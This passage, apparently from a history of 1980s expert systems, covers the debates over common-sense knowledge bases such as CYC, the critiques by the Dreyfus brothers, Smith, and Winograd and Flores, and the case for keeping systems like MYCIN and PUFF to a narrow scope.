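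For the loan application, the program would contain the fact that nobody can have held a job for longer than they have been old enough to work. It could reject the twenty years of employment without a special rule for that form, and the same fact would help a pension adviser or a tax program. The idea is attractive because developers would no longer have to foresee every silly input separately for each system.

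The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that common sense is largely a matter of skill and experience. A person in a strange situation usually sees at once what is relevant, but a program with millions of facts has to search for the few that apply, and adding facts makes the search harder. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox, also objected that the meaning of a statement depends on who uses it and for what, so an encyclopaedia of general facts cannot settle what those facts mean in a particular case.

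Even the Garvan's 650 thyroid rules were hard to maintain without causing side effects. CYC eventually contained tens of millions of statements, which its builders had to divide into separate contexts because some that are true in one (a vampire drinks blood) conflict with others that are true in another (there are no vampires).

Common sense would also do little to correct the errors that users of an advisory program are likely to miss. Any physician would notice that the patient was a car, and McCarthy expected the physician to treat the dehydration. But a physician might well not notice that INTERNIST-1 lacked a rare disease, and everyday knowledge would not have supplied it. Adding common sense therefore suits programs that act without a competent person reading the result, such as automatic loan approval, better than it suits programs that give medical advice. The evidence that it helps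 is thin in any case. Nobody seems to have tested a working expert system on cases from outside its subject and compared the number of bad answers with and without the common-sense store.

### The 1985 debate

In August 1985, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence held a panel on how far expert systems could go. Terry Winograd of Stanford chaired it, with Smith, Stuart Dreyfus of Berkeley and Randall Davis of MIT, who had written the rule-editing tool TEIRESIAS. *AI Magazine* printed the transcript in 1989 as *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?*, with a note that its issues were still just as relevant. The critics on the panel all published longer versions of their arguments around the same time.

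Stuart Dreyfus thought that people follow rules when they begin learning a skill, but that experts recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met before and respond without consulting rules. An expert who has to explain a decision falls back on the rules he learned as a beginner, so a program built from interviews with experts will be competent at best. His brother Hubert conceded in a later talk, *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, that MYCIN had succeeded, but only because its subject was so narrow that it needed no common sense.

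MYCIN's results are hard to reconcile with the stronger form of this argument, since blinded judges rated it as highly as specialists. However, those specialists also worked from written summaries, so they couldn't use any skill they had in seeing how ill a patient looked.

Smith argued that every program contains a model of the world, and that testers can check that the program fits the model, but the model always leaves something out. This argument did not depend on how experts think. His example was an American early-warning system that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Officers disbelieved the warning for reasons that were not in the program.

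In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued that a computer cannot make a commitment or take responsibility for its results. Calling a program an expert encourages people to treat it as though it could, and hides the responsibility of the people who chose what to put in it.

The usual reply from expert-system builders was to keep the task small. In *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) acknowledged that success was often due to a narrow focus. MYCIN's developers similarly concluded that a program like theirs should choose from a list fixed in advance, interpret one snapshot of data instead of monitoring a changing situation, and need only a limited vocabulary. A team could then hope to cover the subject properly, and a person who knew the program's limits could deal with everything else.

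Critics could answer that a patient may have a disease that is not on the program's list, however sensible the list is. The builders needed a way to keep unsuitable cases out, and the systems that doctors used had one. PUFF received only the results of lung tests, and ONCOCIN was used only for patients enrolled on a protocol it contained. Physicians using MYCIN had to decide for themselves whether it covered the patient's illness, which could require the expertise they hoped to get from it.

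A narrow scope makes unexpected situations less frequent but does not eliminate them. A patient on a known protocol can develop an unrelated illness, and a faulty instrument can send PUFF bad measurements. The remaining risk depends on whether the person responsible can recognise such a situation. The specialist who signed a PUFF report could read the measurements and had written hundreds of such reports without help. A general physician who followed MYCIN's advice would have been just as responsible for the patient but much less likely to notice wrong advice.
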